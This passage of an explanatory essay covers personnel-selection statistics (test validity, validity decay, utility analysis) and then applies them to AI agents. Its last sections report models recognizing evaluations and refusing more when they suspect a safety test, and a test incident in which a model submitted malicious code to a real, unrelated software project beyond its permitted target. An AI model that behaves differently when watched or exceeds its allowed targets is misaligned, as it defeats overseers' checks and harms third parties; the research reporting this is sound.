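An employer who drops the ability test can also replace it with another predictor. Sackett and colleagues compared combinations with the same number of predictors and found virtually the same average validity with and without an ability test. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) reached the same conclusion and found that leaving out ability tests substantially reduces differences in hiring rates between Black and White applicants. The two groups' average scores differ by 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests and 0.23 in structured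 interviews.

### The case for general tests

General ability tests have practical advantages that a ranking by validity leaves out. They are cheap, an employer can buy one and use it straight away, and the same test works for any job. Interviewing ten thousand applicants takes many interviewers, and to work out the scoring for empirically keyed biodata, an employer needs a large group of existing workers. Work samples, such as repairing a gearbox, and job knowledge tests only make sense for people who already know the job, so they are not much use for assessing school leavers.

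Ability tests also predict success in training well. Schmidt and Hunter put the tests' validity for training at 0.56, compared with 0.35 for interviews. The 0.56 estimate relies on the disputed correction for range restriction, but Cucina and Hayes cite studies that used other corrections and found similar results. The validity was 0.55 across ten Navy training schools with 26,097 people, and 0.44 for the Armed Forces Qualification Test in a review covering about 224,000 people.

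Cucina and Hayes add that employers who replace ability tests with job knowledge tests are still testing ability, since the two correlate at about 0.50 in Hunter's data.

The knowledge test measures something relevant to performance beyond what it shares with the ability test. If it predicted performance only through that overlap, its validity would be about 0.50 × 0.31, or 0.16, instead of 0.40. With the same figures, adding a knowledge test to an ability test raises validity from 0.31 to 0.42, while adding an ability test to a knowledge test raises it only from 0.40 to 0.42, so for experienced applicants the knowledge test already covers most of what the ability test could contribute.

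Employers can test beginners on how well they learn a task from the job, instead of how well they already do it. In a trainability test, an instructor teaches the applicant a task, watches the applicant do it alone and scores the result. Smith cites a review that compared such tests with later performance, mostly in training. Of the 24 correlations, 20 were significant and ten were above 0.50. The drawback is that employers have to design a separate test for each job and redesign it when the job changes.

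Siegel and Bergman tried a similar method in the 1970s with 99 Navy recruits who had failed the written test for machinist's mate school. The recruits took short lessons in tasks such as cutting gaskets and finding faults, then a test on each. After nine months at sea, these tests predicted five of seven measures of performance better than the Navy's written tests did. After eighteen months they predicted none, while the written tests predicted six.

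Siegel and Bergman suggested that specific skills help people get started, but general ability matters more as the job goes on. Only 54 of the recruits were available for the first follow-up and 34 for the second, and other researchers criticised the statistics, so the reversal could be a fluke. But a larger study by Siegel in 1983, which used commanding officers' ratings, also found the lessons predicted performance better at nine months than at eighteen.

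## Do short tests and long intervals weaken the forecast?

Siegel's short lessons for Navy recruits predicted performance better at nine months than at eighteen, so perhaps a brief test can only forecast the near future. But a test can be short in several ways. It may have few questions, so luck with one or two shifts the score. It may allow little time, which favours people who work fast. Or it may be short only compared with the years of work it is supposed to predict, during which the person or the job can change. An employer can fix the first problem by adding questions, but this doesn't help if the job changes.

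### Few questions, little time

Every answer on a test depends partly on chance, and chance tends to even out over many answers. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for how much a longer test gains:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the present reliability, and k is the new length divided by the old. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.60 raises its reliability to 1.20/1.60, or 0.75. Making the original test five times as long raises it to 3.00/3.40, or 0.88.

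If error-free test scores would correlate 0.40 with the criterion, the observed correlation is 0.40 times the square root of the test's reliability.

| Length of test | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Half | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Original | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Double | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Five times | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Making the test five times as long improves the forecast by only 0.07, while cutting it to a fifth of its original length weakens the forecast by 0.12. Shortening a test therefore does little harm if it remains moderately reliable, but using only a handful of questions can weaken the forecast considerably.

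The formula assumes that the extra questions match the old ones in kind and quality, so it doesn't cover a test that is too narrow. Beier, Kell and Lang (2019), in *Commenting on the “Great Debate”*, give the example of a verbal test that is mostly synonyms and antonyms. Adding a hundred synonym questions would make its scores more consistent, but the test would still leave out reading passages and sentence completion. They warn that researchers who use only a few tests often measure general ability poorly, and admit that employers can rarely give applicants ten or twenty. An employer with fifteen minutes for testing would probably do better with a mixture of questions than with more of one type.

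The Wonderlic, which Campion gave to his mechanics, is such a mixture. It is short in time but not in number of questions, with 50 questions in 12 minutes. That leaves about 14 seconds per question, so the score depends on speed as well as reasoning. Tests like it go back to the American army's attempt to grade recruits in large numbers. According to the textbook chapter *Predictors Based on Stable Worker Traits*, that attempt laid the foundation for modern employment testing.

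Random error can explain only a little of what such a test fails to predict. Even if the Wonderlic's reliability were as low as 0.80, removing all the error would raise its validity by just 12%, for example from 0.31 to 0.35. So a longer Wonderlic probably would not have predicted the mechanics' ratings much better.

### Averaging the outcome

The same formula works for the criterion. The supermarket cashiers' one-week reliability was 0.80, from which the formula predicts 0.94 for four weeks. The actual figure was 0.95. Assuming five shifts a week, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.44 for a single shift.

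A test that would correlate 0.40 with a perfectly reliable measure of cashiers' speed would correlate only 0.27 with their speed on one shift, but 0.36 with their speed over a week and 0.39 over four weeks. A manager who checks the test against one Saturday's figures might reject it even though it forecasts the month quite well. Averaging speed over more shifts produces a more reliable measure, while the correction for criterion error estimates the correlation that such a measure would show.

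The formula assumes that the workers' underlying ranking stays the same. The cashiers' ranking seems to have done so over four weeks, because the formula fitted so well. Over several years the ranking may change, and a test taken before hiring might then predict performance in the first year much better than in the fifth.

### Does validity fade?

In *Adding a Dimension*, Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990) argued that a test's forecast almost always weakens as the interval grows. They collected 54 sequences of validity coefficients, each correlating one test with the same people's performance on at least three later occasions. The studies lasted from eight minutes to nearly 22 years. Some followed student pilots or professional baseball players, and others followed volunteers learning to keep a pointer on a moving target.

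Validity fell over time in 44 of the 54 sequences. The average drop from beginning to end was 0.15, which is large given that a typical observed validity is about 0.24. The correlation also fell in all of another 23 sequences, where the predictor was an earlier measurement of the same performance or ability. Hulin and colleagues liken the first trial of a task to a job sample taken before hiring, so this evidence suggests that work samples would also become less predictive over time.

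The decline grew after correction for two statistical problems that could have caused it. If people's performance becomes more alike with practice, or harder to measure reliably, later correlations will fall for that reason alone. Where it was possible to correct for both, the average decline was 0.60 and the median was 0.29.

These corrected figures are questionable. One of the drops was 1.21, so even a perfect correlation of 1 would fall to −0.21. About 90% of the sequences came without reliabilities, so the researchers estimated them from the correlations between neighbouring trials where they could. The uncorrected figure of 0.15 doesn't depend on these estimates.

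A more serious objection is that few of the studies in the collection were field studies pairing a predictor with a criterion, as Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992) point out in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*. How well someone follows a moving target for an hour is weak evidence of how well an engineer will perform in their fifth year at a company.

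Undergraduate grades are an exception in the collection. In more than 20 law schools, they predicted law school grades as well at the end of the three years of study as at the beginning, while scores on the law school admission test predicted those grades less and less well. Hulin and colleagues see no obvious explanation. Undergraduate grades, unlike the admission test, may also reflect the motivation to keep studying. If so, how long a forecast stays accurate may depend partly on whether the predictor measures maximum or typical performance.

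### Changing work or changing people?

Validity could fade because practice changes the abilities a task requires. A cashier's speed may depend at first on remembering the till codes and later on quick hands. Edwin Fleishman, who studied how people learn tasks that require coordination, gave this explanation.

*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, a study of people who practised the same cognitive tasks, found that practice weakened some correlations between cognitive measures. Before practice, the tasks meant to measure perceptual speed correlated 0.58 with the speed section of an established intelligence test, and afterwards only 0.28. Correlations between working memory tasks and reasoning also fell, from 0.82–0.96 to 0.50–0.68. But memory for specific events correlated with the matching section of the test about as strongly after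 practice as before.

The job may also change. A good programmer who becomes a team leader spends the day on budgets and staff disputes, and a test that predicted how well they would code may be little use for predicting how well they manage.

Another explanation is that people's abilities change by different amounts, so a test that was accurate when they took it goes out of date. In 1974 Randall Dunham compared this explanation with Fleishman's in a tracking experiment. If practice had changed the participants' abilities, tests taken after training should have predicted the final trials as well as tests taken before training predicted the first ones. The later tests predicted the final trial better than the earlier tests did, but not as well as the earlier tests had predicted the first trials. Dunham concluded that changing abilities explained part of the decline, and found no evidence that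 the task's requirements changed.

The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys suggested a social cause. People who see that they are behind their group try harder, and those well ahead ease off, so the group becomes more alike. The test would then predict differences within the group less well, but the employer could still have gained by hiring a group with a high average. This explanation seems more likely to hold for trainee pilots than for laboratory volunteers, who barely meet one another.

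The explanation matters to employers because retesting workers on the same abilities will improve the forecast if those abilities have changed, but won't help much if the work requires different ones.

Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, separated the two using up to four consecutive years of high school students' test scores and four years of the same students' college grades. They compared how well older and newer scores predicted the same year's grades. The age of the scores had only a modest effect on validity, while changes in what determined the students' grades reduced it much more. This goes against Dunham's conclusion, and four years of college resemble a job much more than a tracking experiment does.

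Adults' test scores are also fairly stable. The meta-analysis *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, 2024) found that 20-year-olds' scores correlated 0.76 with their scores five years later, and that stability remained high into late adulthood. Measurement error lowers this correlation. If the test's reliability were 0.90, the underlying abilities would correlate about 0.84. If only present ability affects performance, a score that correlates 0.31 with performance soon after the test would still correlate 0.26 with performance five years later.

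An old score is less useful for judging one person. At a correlation of 0.76, the best forecast of someone's present IQ from a score from five years earlier is typically off by about ten points, enough to move an average person into the top or bottom quarter. In *On the myth and the reality of the temporal validity degradation*, Reeve and Bonaccio (2011) conclude from a broad review that validity holds up reasonably well over time and that most of the apparent decay comes from changes in the work. But they think an old score probably does become less useful for decisions about individuals.

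### Thirty-one military occupations

The largest direct test uses data from the American military's hands-on performance tests. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024), in *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, analysed the records of 10,088 people in 31 occupations to see whether scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test made less difference to job-specific performance among people who had served longer. Across the occupations, the interaction between test score and experience was close to zero, meaning that the scores made about as much difference among people who had served longer.

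*Domain-General Models of Expertise*, an earlier handbook chapter by the same researchers (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019), gives the correlations in these data by length of service.

| Time in service | People | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 747 | 0.34 |
| 13 to 24 months | 5,234 | 0.21 |
| 25 to 36 months | 2,338 | 0.19 |
| 37 months or more | 1,769 | 0.22 |

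The correlation drops by more than a third after the first year, far too much to be chance, and then stays level. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the qualification test has a 61% chance of being in the top half on the hands-on test in the first year, and about a 57% chance after that.

In the 2019 analysis, the interaction between ability and experience explained only 0.05% of the variation in performance. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the qualification test went with performing about 0.23 standard deviations better among people with fairly little experience, and about 0.19 among those with a lot. This near-zero interaction is compatible with validity falling after the first year, because only 7% of the sample were in their first year. Ability still matters for experienced personnel, but a study of new recruits would overestimate how much.

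Average scores showed a similar pattern. Hambrick and colleagues report that the National Research Council divided service members into four ability groups and found that their scores on the hands-on tests differed by about ten points in the first year and five or six afterwards. But even the most experienced members of the lowest group had not reached the highest group's starting level.

Unlike the studies that Hulin and colleagues collected, this project tested each person's performance only once. Those with more than three years' service were different people from the new recruits, and some who started with them had left. If the weakest left first, range restriction could account for some of the drop. Departures could also hide changes in who performs best, and researchers can see those changes only by testing the same people repeatedly.

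Evidence on expertise outside the military is mixed and mostly comes from small samples. Of the studies that Hambrick and colleagues reviewed, on skills from surgery to the board game Go, three found that ability mattered less among more expert people, ten did not, and two were unclear. In a meta-analysis of chess, reasoning ability correlated with skill at 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones. However, nearly all the unranked players were young and nearly all the ranked ones were adults, so the difference may not be due to expertise.

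### What happens to everyday work?

The 2024 study tested military personnel on set tasks while they were observed. It therefore shows that ability continues to predict what experienced people can do when an examiner asks them, but not whether it predicts what they do on an ordinary day. Their motivation may also change over the years in ways that an enlistment test can't predict.

Supervisors' ratings at least cover ordinary work. In 1986 Michael McDaniel examined General Aptitude Test Battery records for 16,058 civilian workers. The correlation between test scores and ratings was somewhat lower for more experienced workers, but it was still 0.20 among those with more than ten years in the job. In 1988 Schmidt, Hunter and two colleagues studied 1,474 soldiers in four jobs, including cook and tank crewman, using both work samples and supervisors' ratings. Over the first five years, the correlation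 with ability stayed between 0.38 and 0.42 for work samples and between 0.18 and 0.36 for ratings.

Neither study suggests that the link between ability and ratings disappears as people gain experience. It is less certain how far that applies to typical performance, because supervisors may mostly see people at their best. Several years of till records, matched with cashiers' test scores from before they were hired, would be better evidence, because tills count items whether or not a supervisor is watching.

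## What decisions can a modest correlation support?

A store that hires the tenth of its applicants who score highest on a cognitive test will get noticeably better cashiers on average, even if the test's validity is only 0.22. But it won't know much about how any one of those cashiers will work. The table shows both for the three estimates of how well cognitive tests predict job performance. It assumes that scores and performance follow a bell curve, and "average" means the average performance if the store hired every applicant.

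| Validity | Chance that someone in the top half on the test is in the top half on the job | Mean performance of the top tenth of scorers | Chance that one person from the top tenth performs above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 57% | 0.39 standard deviations above average | 65% |
| 0.31 | 60% | 0.54 above | 71% |
| 0.51 | 67% | 0.90 above | 84% |

The first chance is one half plus arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. The top tenth of scorers average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on the test, and expected performance rises by r standard deviations for each standard deviation of test score. At a validity of 0.31, their expected mean performance is therefore 0.31 × 1.755, or 0.54 standard deviations above the overall mean.

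If the store hires one person at that validity, it has a 29% chance of getting someone worse than the average applicant. If it hires ten, the chance that their average is below the applicant average is about 4%, and with a hundred it is close to zero. Large employers can therefore benefit from a test that would be a poor guide for a family hiring one nanny.

### Is 0.31 a lot?

In 1979 Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and two colleagues used this kind of reasoning to criticize the common practice of judging a test by its squared validity coefficient, which is treated as the share of variation explained. Squaring 0.31 gives just under 10%. A manager who hears that a test leaves 90% of the variation in performance unexplained may well conclude that it isn't worth buying.

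In the 1940s, the psychologist Hubert Brogden showed that the gain from hiring top scorers is proportional to the validity coefficient itself, not its square. Hiring the top tenth of scorers on a perfect test would raise mean performance by 1.755 standard deviations. A test with a validity of 0.31 raises it by 0.54, which is 31% as much. Oh and Le make the same argument against squaring. A validity of 0.40 gives twice the gain of 0.20, but squaring the figures makes it look four times as good.

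When a test is used to forecast one person's performance, the standard deviation of the forecast's error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of performance. At a validity of 0.31 that factor is 0.95, so the test removes only 5% of the uncertainty. Schmidt and his colleagues were right about hiring, because the same test delivers 31% of the possible benefit to an employer choosing among many applicants. But the pessimists have a point, since it hardly narrows the range of what a particular applicant might do.

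### The Taylor-Russell tables

Employers often care less about average performance than about how many of the people they hire will be good enough. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables for this purpose in 1939. As O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables* explains, the user looks up three numbers:

- the base rate, which is the proportion of present employees the employer considers satisfactory
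- the selection ratio, which is the proportion of applicants the employer will hire
- the validity coefficient

The tables then give the success ratio, the proportion of the new hires who will be satisfactory. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* points out that medical researchers call this the positive predictive value, the chance that someone with a positive test result has the disease.

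The calculation again assumes bell curves. At a validity of 0.31, it gives these success ratios:

| Base rate | Top 90% hired | Top half hired | Top tenth hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 27% | 38% |
| 50% | 52% | 60% | 71% |
| 80% | 82% | 87% | 93% |

The validity is the same in all nine cells, but the test's usefulness varies widely. An employer who has to hire nine out of ten applicants gains almost nothing. In a job that only a fifth of people do well, an employer who can hire just the top tenth nearly doubles the success ratio, though most of the hires will still be unsatisfactory.

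The tables treat everyone above the line as equally good and everyone below it as equally bad. In 1965 Naylor and Shine published a table that instead gives the average gain in performance, in standard deviations. In an example from *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to software for such calculations, an employer hires the top fifth of applicants using a test with a validity of 0.35, for a gain of 0.49. Hiring the top tenth with a weaker test gives a gain of 0.54, so finding more applicants can be as useful as finding a better test.

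### From standard deviations to dollars

To compare the gain with the cost of testing, an employer has to express it in money. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser added testing costs to Brogden's model in 1965, and the result is known as the Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula:

gain = (people hired × SDy × r × mean test score of those hired) − (applicants tested × cost per test)

The mean test score is measured in standard deviations above the applicant average. SDy is the standard deviation of job performance measured in money, which is roughly how much more a worker one standard deviation above average is worth to the employer than an average worker.

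Suppose a store tests 100 applicants at $20 each and hires the top ten as cashiers at $30,000 a year. If SDy is $12,000 and validity is 0.31, the cashiers' work is worth about $65,300 more a year (10 × 12,000 × 0.31 × 1.755). After the one-time $2,000 testing cost, the store gains about $63,300 in the first year and $65,300 in each later year the cashiers stay.

SDy can matter more than validity. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, compare two employers who each hire the top 40% of applicants. The first uses a test with a validity of 0.25 for a job where SDy is $30,000, and gains $7,243 per hire before costs. The second uses a test with a validity of 0.65, but SDy is only $5,000, so it gains $3,139. SDy tends to be higher in complex jobs, where workers have more freedom to do the work well or badly.

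SDy is also the hardest number for employers to obtain. In 1979, Schmidt and his colleagues proposed asking supervisors. In their study, supervisors of computer programmers estimated the yearly dollar value of what programmers at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles produce. If these values follow a bell curve, those points are about one standard deviation apart, so the average of the two gaps estimates SDy.

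Cabrera and Raju report that supervisors often give very different values for the same percentile, and that some can't or won't distinguish the 50th from the 85th. Myors, Carstairs and Todorov (2002) prepared participants to work with percentiles and gave them all the information they needed to estimate them, but the estimates were still "grossly in error". As a shortcut, Hunter and Schmidt also suggested taking 40% of average salary as a low estimate of SDy and 70% as a high one. The $12,000 for the cashiers comes from the 40% rule.

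Applying the formula to millions of workers multiplies the errors. Hunter estimated that American employment offices could have saved employers about $80 billion by using their aptitude battery to fill jobs in 1980. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, by the National Academy of Sciences panel that questioned Hunter's range restriction correction, examines his figures one by one.

| Input | Hunter | Panel |
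|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| SDy as a share of wages | 40% | 20% |
| Mean test score of those hired | 1.76 | 1.40 |
| Gain in output, as a share of wages | 35% | 5.6% |

The panel lowered SDy because it averaged only 16% of wages in six studies of jobs like those the offices filled, such as grocery clerk and drill-press operator. The panel lowered validity partly because Hunter had compared testing with random hiring. Most employers already have some way of choosing workers, so they gain only the improvement in validity over their current method. The panel also pointed out that Hunter had no reason to correct for range restriction if employers had been hiring at random, because their workers would have been as varied as the applicants.

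These changes, and a discount for savings in later years, reduce the $80 billion to about $10 billion. If nine out of ten applicants find work somewhere, the figure falls to $1.5 billion. Even that would not be a gain for the whole economy, because the workers one firm turns away go to another. The panel published its own figures reluctantly and said putting the gains in dollars "lends a false precision to the analysis".

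The formula still works for the simpler question of whether to test at all. *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs* (Zeidner and Johnson, 1989) includes break-even analysis among the formula's uses. The store in the example recovers its $2,000 within a year if SDy is at least $370. No plausible estimate for a cashier is that low, so the store can buy the test without knowing whether the gain will be $60,000 or $20,000.

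### Whose performance is worth the money?

Even if the supervisors' estimates are accurate, the formula has a more basic problem. It multiplies a validity coefficient by the money value of performance, and the two may refer to different kinds of performance. Boudreau (1995), in *Future Utility Analysis Research*, notes that researchers often measure validity against something specific, such as how much people learn, but base SDy on the value of overall performance. Multiplying them makes sense only if the two kinds of performance are almost perfectly correlated.

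Klehe and Latham cite Boudreau's earlier point that a money estimate will be off if a test is validated against one kind of performance and the money depends on another. For example, a cashier's value to the store depends on typical performance over ordinary shifts, but the store may have checked its test against a timed trial, which measures maximum performance. In Hunter's 1983 data, cognitive tests had a validity of 0.49 for hands-on tests, and maximum and typical performance correlate at about 0.42 across studies. If the test predicted everyday work only through what that work shares with the trial, its validity for everyday work would be 0.49 × 0.42, or 0.21. A store that put 0.49 into the formula would then estimate more than twice its actual gain before costs. The true validity could well be higher than 0.21, since ability may help on ordinary shifts in ways a trial doesn't capture,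 but the store can't find out from the trial.

Boudreau prefers to start from behaviour that managers can see. He and a colleague studied a fast-food restaurant whose managers worried about the size of yogurt servings. Nobody could work out an SDy for the staff, so the researchers measured how feedback changed the servings and calculated the saving in yogurt. The estimate covered only one part of the job, but it put a money value on the same behaviour the researchers had measured.

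Managers seem to be wary of the dollar figures too. Cabrera and Raju describe an experiment by Latham and Whyte in which managers were less likely to support a new hiring method after seeing its estimated money value. Most later studies did not replicate this result, and managers responded better to clearer explanations, but no study found them strongly enthusiastic.

### Ranking candidates and certifying one

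All of these calculations are about choosing some candidates over others. For that, an employer only needs to know who is likely to do better, and a validity coefficient measures how well a test predicts this. An airline deciding whether a pilot may carry passengers needs to know whether that pilot can do specific things, such as land safely in fog. Knowing that the pilot is probably better than most applicants doesn't settle this, because it's possible that none of them can.

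To certify someone against a fixed standard, an employer needs a forecast of the person's performance and an estimate of how wrong the forecast might be. Suppose that cashiers average 17 items per minute over a month, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the store requires at least 15. Without any test, 84% of applicants would meet the standard. For an applicant who scores 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on a test with a validity of 0.31, the forecast is 18.1 items per minute with a standard error of 1.9, which gives a 95% chance of meeting the standard.

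That may be good enough for a supermarket. But if the store wanted to be 99% sure, it would need an applicant who scored 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one in 20,000 scores that high. If the test's validity were 0.90, a score barely above average would be enough.

Certification also depends on the level of performance, which a correlation does not measure. If a new till slowed every cashier by 2 items per minute, the share of applicants who met the standard would fall from 84% to 50%, but the validity coefficient would not change.

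Allred's *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* recommends an expectancy chart, which shows what proportion of people at each level of test score go on to succeed. Allred made up data for several sets of 1,000 people, with test and performance scores from 0 to 50, and counted any performance score above 25 as a success.

| Validity | Successes among the highest scorers | Successes among the lowest scorers |
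|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.52 | 79% | 14% |
| 0.19 | 67% | 41% |

Even at 0.52, which is better than most hiring methods achieve, a fifth of the very best scorers fail.

Two more of Allred's invented groups have the same validity, 0.65, but would lead to very different decisions. In one, high scorers all perform well, while low scorers perform at every level. This can happen when a test partly measures experience, because some people who lack it will gain it on the job. In the other group, low scorers reliably do badly and high scorers vary. An employer for whom one bad hire would be a disaster could use the first test, but would reject many people who would have succeeded. With the second test, some of the people hired would perform badly wherever the employer set the cutoff. The validity coefficient doesn't show which kind of test the employer has, because it averages over all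 the scores, and certification depends on the errors near the cutoff.

Choosing among AI agents is mostly a ranking problem. Suppose a company has five agents to choose from and a diagnostic that correlates 0.31 with their success on long runs. The best of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the top scorer improves expected performance by 0.36 standard deviations over picking at random. That gain is worth having if the diagnostic is inexpensive, and at worst the company chooses a weaker agent from its list.

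Approving an agent to work unattended is closer to certifying the pilot. The company needs to know how often the agent will fail and how far off that estimate could be, because even the best of the five agents might fall short. It also can't rely on its errors of judgment averaging out, as an employer hiring a hundred cashiers can. Luck on individual runs will even out over ten thousand of them, but an error in judging the agent itself will affect every run.

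## Does the distinction between maximum and typical performance apply to AI agents?

An AI developer typically tests a model on fairly short tasks, with settings chosen to maximize its performance, and customers then use it for varied work that nobody scores. This closely resembles the cashier's timed trial followed by a month at the till. But the three conditions for maximum performance (a known evaluation, an accepted instruction to do one's best, and a short task) have only partial counterparts in an agent.

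### Do models recognize tests?

A cashier can see the supervisor with the stopwatch, whereas a model can recognize a test only from the text and files it is given, though these often reveal one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Each model was asked up to five questions about every record, such as whether it came from a test suite or from real use, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

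The models correctly gave a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the same company's older ones.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because asking a model whether it is in a test prompts it to look for one. The figures also depend on which models' sessions serve as examples of ordinary use. All the models tended to rate sessions from Anthropic's Claude models as more like ordinary use than sessions from other companies' models.

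It is harder to measure how often a model recognizes a test without being asked, because researchers can only count the cases where its written reasoning mentions one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts.

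### What does recognizing a test change?

The price-searching students worked harder when they were observed. Most of the evidence on AI models concerns what they will or won't do, rather than how hard they work, and the effect of observation depends on what kind of test they seem to be in.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of the 55 harmful requests that most often led it to mention a test. They sorted the answers by what the user was testing, according to the model's reasoning.

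| What the reasoning described as under test | Answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| Abilities, such as following instructions | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| Safety, such as willingness to refuse | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The model refused 79.8% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a safety test and 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test. Part of this gap may come from differences between the requests, since the most dangerous ones may both look like safety tests and draw more refusals. The gap is still large when every request is given equal weight, at 73.6% against 38.8%.

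*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a related experiment that varied the wording around harmful requests. Models complied about five percentage points less often on average when the prompt described the situation as real, and also when it mentioned a grader. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one small model. Whether the answer seems to have consequences may matter more than whether the model is being watched, since "real" and "graded" should have had different effects if being watched were the main factor.

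Researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test itself changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models took covert actions, but it also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that recognizing a test and changing behavior because of it vary independently.

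There is less evidence on whether recognising a test improves performance on ordinary tasks. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the small open model GPT-OSS-20B the same maths problems in an exam style and a casual style, with 50 runs for each combination of style and reasoning setting. The exam style made the reasoning about 300 to 360 characters longer. It raised accuracy by 2 points (one more correct answer) at the medium reasoning setting and by 12 points (six more) at the high one, and even the larger gain could be chance. In a code repair task at the high setting, the exam style made the model much better at putting its answer in the required format, but its repairs were no more likely to pass the content check.

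Ahmed and colleagues also compared a "watched" prompt, which warned that someone would review the reasoning, with an "unwatched" one. With 24 runs each, the model got one fewer problem right with the watched prompt at the medium setting and two more at the high setting. These prompts only weakly imitate an experimenter entering the room, because the watched prompt also asked for the steps and the unwatched one asked for a brief answer. Still, neither comparison gives much reason to think that this model performed below its best when nothing indicated a test.

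### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from an accident during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

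*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used 100 simulated challenges to measure how common such behaviour was. Each challenge named a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

| Model | Developer | Share of samples with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
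| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to mention that the challenge might be a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Mythos 5's reasoning raised this possibility in only 2% of samples. (When the researchers asked afterwards what the challenge was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test, so what a model can recognize when asked is a poor guide to what it mentions unprompted.)

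Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognizing when someone is checking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about what explains the improvement. The institute's caution seems justified for the simulated challenges, because training and awareness changed together from one model to the next.

 

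GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its own tool calls as fabricated in 89% of samples, yet the model attempted an attack in 32%. Recognizing a simulation is different from recognizing a test of conduct. Li and colleagues warn that a model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because nothing in a simulation seems to have consequences. By contrast, a supervisor standing by the till is much more likely to change every cashier's behavior in the same direction.

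The 0% for GPT-5.5 isn't clear evidence of good conduct either. When it didn't go through with an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not the limits of the task.

Models can also mistake real work for a test, which people on an ordinary shift rarely do. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

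### Who decides how hard an agent tries?

Workers decide how much effort to put in, but an agent's operator sets much of the agent's effort in advance by choosing the prompt, the tools, and the maximum number of tokens (fragments of text) the model may process.

Evaluators often test agents under generous conditions. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with internet access and without some safety filters, to find out what they can do. It has also found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable agents appear and how difficult a task they can solve. UK AISI reports that in its simulated cyberattacks, Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Even a generous test may therefore fall short of the model's maximum, and a company that sets a low limit to save money will see worse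 performance than the test showed. The company can close that part of the gap by paying for more tokens, but a store can't raise its cashiers' performance by changing a setting.

A model's score also depends on the prompt. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian-language tests, reports each model's score with its best prompt, which it calls "maximum performance", and its average over several prompts. If four prompts give accuracies of 58%, 60%, 64% and 70%, the maximum is 70% and the average is 63%. Someone who can find the best prompt in advance can use the 70% figure. But if the prompts are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the 70% is more like Sackett's run of ten free throws, and the next score will probably be lower.

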